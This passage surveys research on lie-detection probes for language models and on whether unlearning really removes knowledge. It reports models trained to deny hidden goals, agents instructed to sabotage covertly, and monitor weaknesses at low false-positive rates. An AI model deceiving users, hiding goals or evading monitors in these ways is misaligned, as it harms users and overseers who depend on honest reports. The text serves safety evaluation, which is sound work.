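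A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC on three other datasets was between 0.606 and 0.874, while probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950. When they used labelled examples from a new dataset to select 8 to 15 principal components, a probe trained only on the role-play data did almost as well as the probes trained on the new datasets. Selecting the same number of components by variance worked far less well on two of the three datasets, so variance was again a poor guide to which components mattered.

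### What the probes respond to

A probe can score well by tracking something that usually goes with lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines this using 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers told three language models to adopt each persona, then compared the false answers with true ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

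Most of the eight earlier probes the researchers tested separated the answers well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) was enough to tell the true answers from the false ones. To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the persona's prompt.

They also built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have. In the compliance test, the model has to give its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In one of the other tests, the false answer is the more likely one, and in the other, it matches what a persona privately believes.

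The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where instructions demand a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

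An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always rated the wrong answer more truthful, presumably because the wrong answer was the obedient one. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Passing tests for known confounders therefore doesn't rule out others, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

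The probe in the last row is the paper's own. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands a false answer, so the probe can't treat obedience as a sign of truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since the training data were designed to remove that confounder. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 across all three models and both arrangements of prompts.

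These scores depend on a particular definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. That definition suits a monitor meant to catch false content whatever its cause, but meeting it doesn't show that a model playing a flat-earther intends to deceive anyone.

### Evidence about belief

Testing a claim about belief or intent requires examples in which researchers know what the model believes or intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples are lacking. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make them believe anything. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement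 is sincere.

Cooney and colleagues tried to provide better examples by training 13 models to hide something. One model treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The researchers kept only lies where the model's chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

Two kinds of probe that worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

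| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, so part of the failure came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set on ordinary responses. A language model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select the lies. Testing a lie detector is partly circular because researchers must already have some way to detect a lie to show that a model is lying, so the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

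Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They trained probes, some of which combined many tokens and layers, on 152,980 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. The probes had to separate a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the other.

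This supports the strong hope better than prompted lies do, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone isn't enough to identify a lie. However, simply comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny the lie when asked a follow-up question worked about as well as one of the best probes (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908 for the probe).

A low probe score in one context is weak evidence about what a model would do in another, so a safety claim based on such scores has to be narrow. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that promotes a fictional cloud company, and denies doing so, when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt describes the user as a free customer, the model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, no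 more than its false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the persona active for free customers may not "believe" it has the goal.

Showing that a model uses the signal would also require an intervention, as with refusal directions. Yoo and Skapars say they did not intervene on their components.

### From AUROC to alarms

Detection needs a threshold but no such intervention. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detection in simulated workplaces where they had told some AI agents to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

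At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor did. Yet the best AUROCs were close, at 0.987 for probes and 0.977 for text monitors in one setting, and 0.980 and 0.976 in the other.

Two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC even if one detects far more cases at low false-positive rates, because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Suppose one detector's detection rate is 25 percentage points higher than the other's at every false-positive rate below 1%, and the two are equal everywhere else. Their AUROCs then differ by only 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.0025.

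The comparison is limited because the text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and the agents were following instructions to sabotage. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection. They warn that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

In *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a probe for false claims in agents' reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of these claims at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by other models. It could detect false reports, but it had no access to the beliefs of the agents that wrote them.

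Detection rates can also depend on small details of how the threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe classified each response by its average token score. Correcting this lowered detection on the role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

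**Base rates** matter even more. The precision of a detector is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = (detection rate × deceptive share) / (detection rate × deceptive share + false-positive rate × honest share)

Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive responses, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and monitors a model that deceives once in every 1,000 responses. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, so the probe's precision is about 8%. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses, the same probe would have a precision of 99% and the same AUROC.

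A precision of 8% can be useful if people have time to review 1,089 flagged responses to find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. The same precision would be unacceptable if every flag automatically shut down a customer's service.

A second check with the same error rates would leave 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones, but only if the two checks make independent errors. If both flag fiction as deception, many of the false alarms will remain.

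The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct without a second check. Confirming a rate that low takes more than 3,000 honest responses, because a probe that raises no false alarms on 3,000 could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.1%.

### Whether training changed only what was intended

Developers may also cite a high similarity to the original model as evidence that further training changed or removed only what they intended. Research on unlearning tests this kind of claim. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data (the forget set) without harming its performance on the rest (the retain set).

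In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied several unlearning methods to language models, then briefly fine-tuned the models to see whether the lost abilities came back. After a single unlearning request, accuracy on the forget set fell, but for one of the methods, CKA with the original model stayed near 1 in every layer they plotted. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set brought accuracy back close to its original 78.9%, so the unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

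They also used gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, to carry out 100 unlearning requests in a row on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. The distance in the table measures how far activations moved within the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over layers.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Distance from original | Forget-set accuracy after fine-tuning |
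|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133 | 2.1% |

All three models did badly on both the forget set and the retain set. Only the first two recovered with fine-tuning, and the activation distance had distinguished them from the third beforehand, which the output tests had not. Xu and colleagues explain that small changes to the weights, particularly near the output, can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal activations intact.

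The same results count against using CKA to show that training changed little else. The score stayed near 1 while the model's answers changed, so it could stay near 1 through other, unintended changes. A high score also can't prove that the knowledge remained, because CKA gives little weight to small components. The recovery after fine-tuning is better evidence that it remained, although a model that had never seen the forget set might learn it quickly too.

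Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, added this baseline by retraining ten image networks from scratch without one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They compared these with networks that had learned the class and then unlearned it. They then fine-tuned the networks on five images of the missing class and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until accuracy on that class reached 90%. SSD, POUR-D, SCRUB and Amnesiac are unlearning methods.

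| Network | Accuracy on the class | CKA with retrained networks, on the class | Epochs to recover | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | – | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | – | 0 of 3 |

All four methods had removed the class, as measured by accuracy. But on that class, the activations of the resulting networks differed from those of the retrained networks much more than the retrained networks' activations differed from one another. The useful baseline here is the variation between retrained networks, not the chance level from shuffling the inputs.

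The fine-tuning results show that a low CKA can have different causes. The SSD and POUR-D networks recovered the missing class faster than the retrained networks and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained networks. This suggests they still held useful information about it. SCRUB also recovered quickly, but this is weak evidence because its accuracy on the other classes fell to 0%. Amnesiac had the lowest CKA with the retrained networks of the four, but it never recovered the class, so there was no sign that the class was easy to restore.

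Yong and colleagues treat their test as one-sided. A score outside the range of the retrained networks shows that unlearning didn't reproduce the effect of retraining, but a score inside it doesn't prove that the information is gone. They tested small image networks, but retraining a large language model for comparison is usually too expensive.

Probe accuracy needs the same baseline. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that accuracy on a forgotten class fell to nearly zero within a few training steps, while a linear probe could still recover the class almost as well as before. But a network that never saw the class may also separate it from others, using features it learned for other purposes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore takes the unlearned network's probe accuracy and subtracts that of a network retrained without the class. Yong and colleagues' probes recovered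 the missing class with 70% to 83% accuracy after unlearning and 45.1% after retraining, a gap of 25 to 38 percentage points.

Any claim about what training left unchanged depends on which inputs are tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their cloud-company model to stay close to the original model for free customers. Someone who compared the two models' answers only on free customers' prompts would find almost no change and miss the hidden goal.

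### What to report

The table below applies the whole procedure to one example of each claim.

| Item | Probe for sabotage | Unlearning with SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The probe flags sabotage by an AI agent | SSD removed one image class |
| Number | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 0% accuracy on the class; CKA of 0.60 with retrained networks |
| Invariance assumed | None: the probe's weights are fixed, so it needs retesting whenever the model changes | Rotation and uniform scaling |
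| Baseline | Text monitors that see the agent's actions | CKA of 0.78 to 0.84 between retrained networks |
| Intervention | Not needed for detection | Fine-tuning on five images, which restored the class sooner than in retrained networks |
| Inputs tested | Simulated tasks in which researchers told agents to sabotage | CIFAR-10 images |
| Permitted wording | "On these tasks, the probe flags more sabotage steps than the text monitor at the same false-positive rate" | "The network no longer names the class, but its activations differ from those of retrained networks and the class is easier to restore" |

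Stronger claims need more evidence. None of the studies above would justify saying that a model has no hidden goal or that unlearning has permanently removed knowledge from it.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| High AUROC on one dataset | "The probe separates deceptive from honest responses in this dataset" |
| A threshold fixed in advance, tested on new kinds of deception and on known confounders | "In these settings, the probe catches this share of deceptive responses at this false-positive rate" |
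| The same, with an estimate of how often the model deceives in deployment | "We expect about this share of flags to be correct" |
| Independent evidence of the model's beliefs, and interventions on the signal that change its behaviour as predicted | "In these contexts, the probe tracks a signal of the model's belief that the model uses" |
| CKA near 1 with the original model | "On these inputs, the main directions of variation changed little" |
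| Lower accuracy on the forget set and stable accuracy on the retain set | "The model no longer gives these answers, and its performance on the retained tasks held up" |
| The same, with activations in the range of retrained models and no faster recovery after fine-tuning | "These tests found no sign that the removed information remains" |
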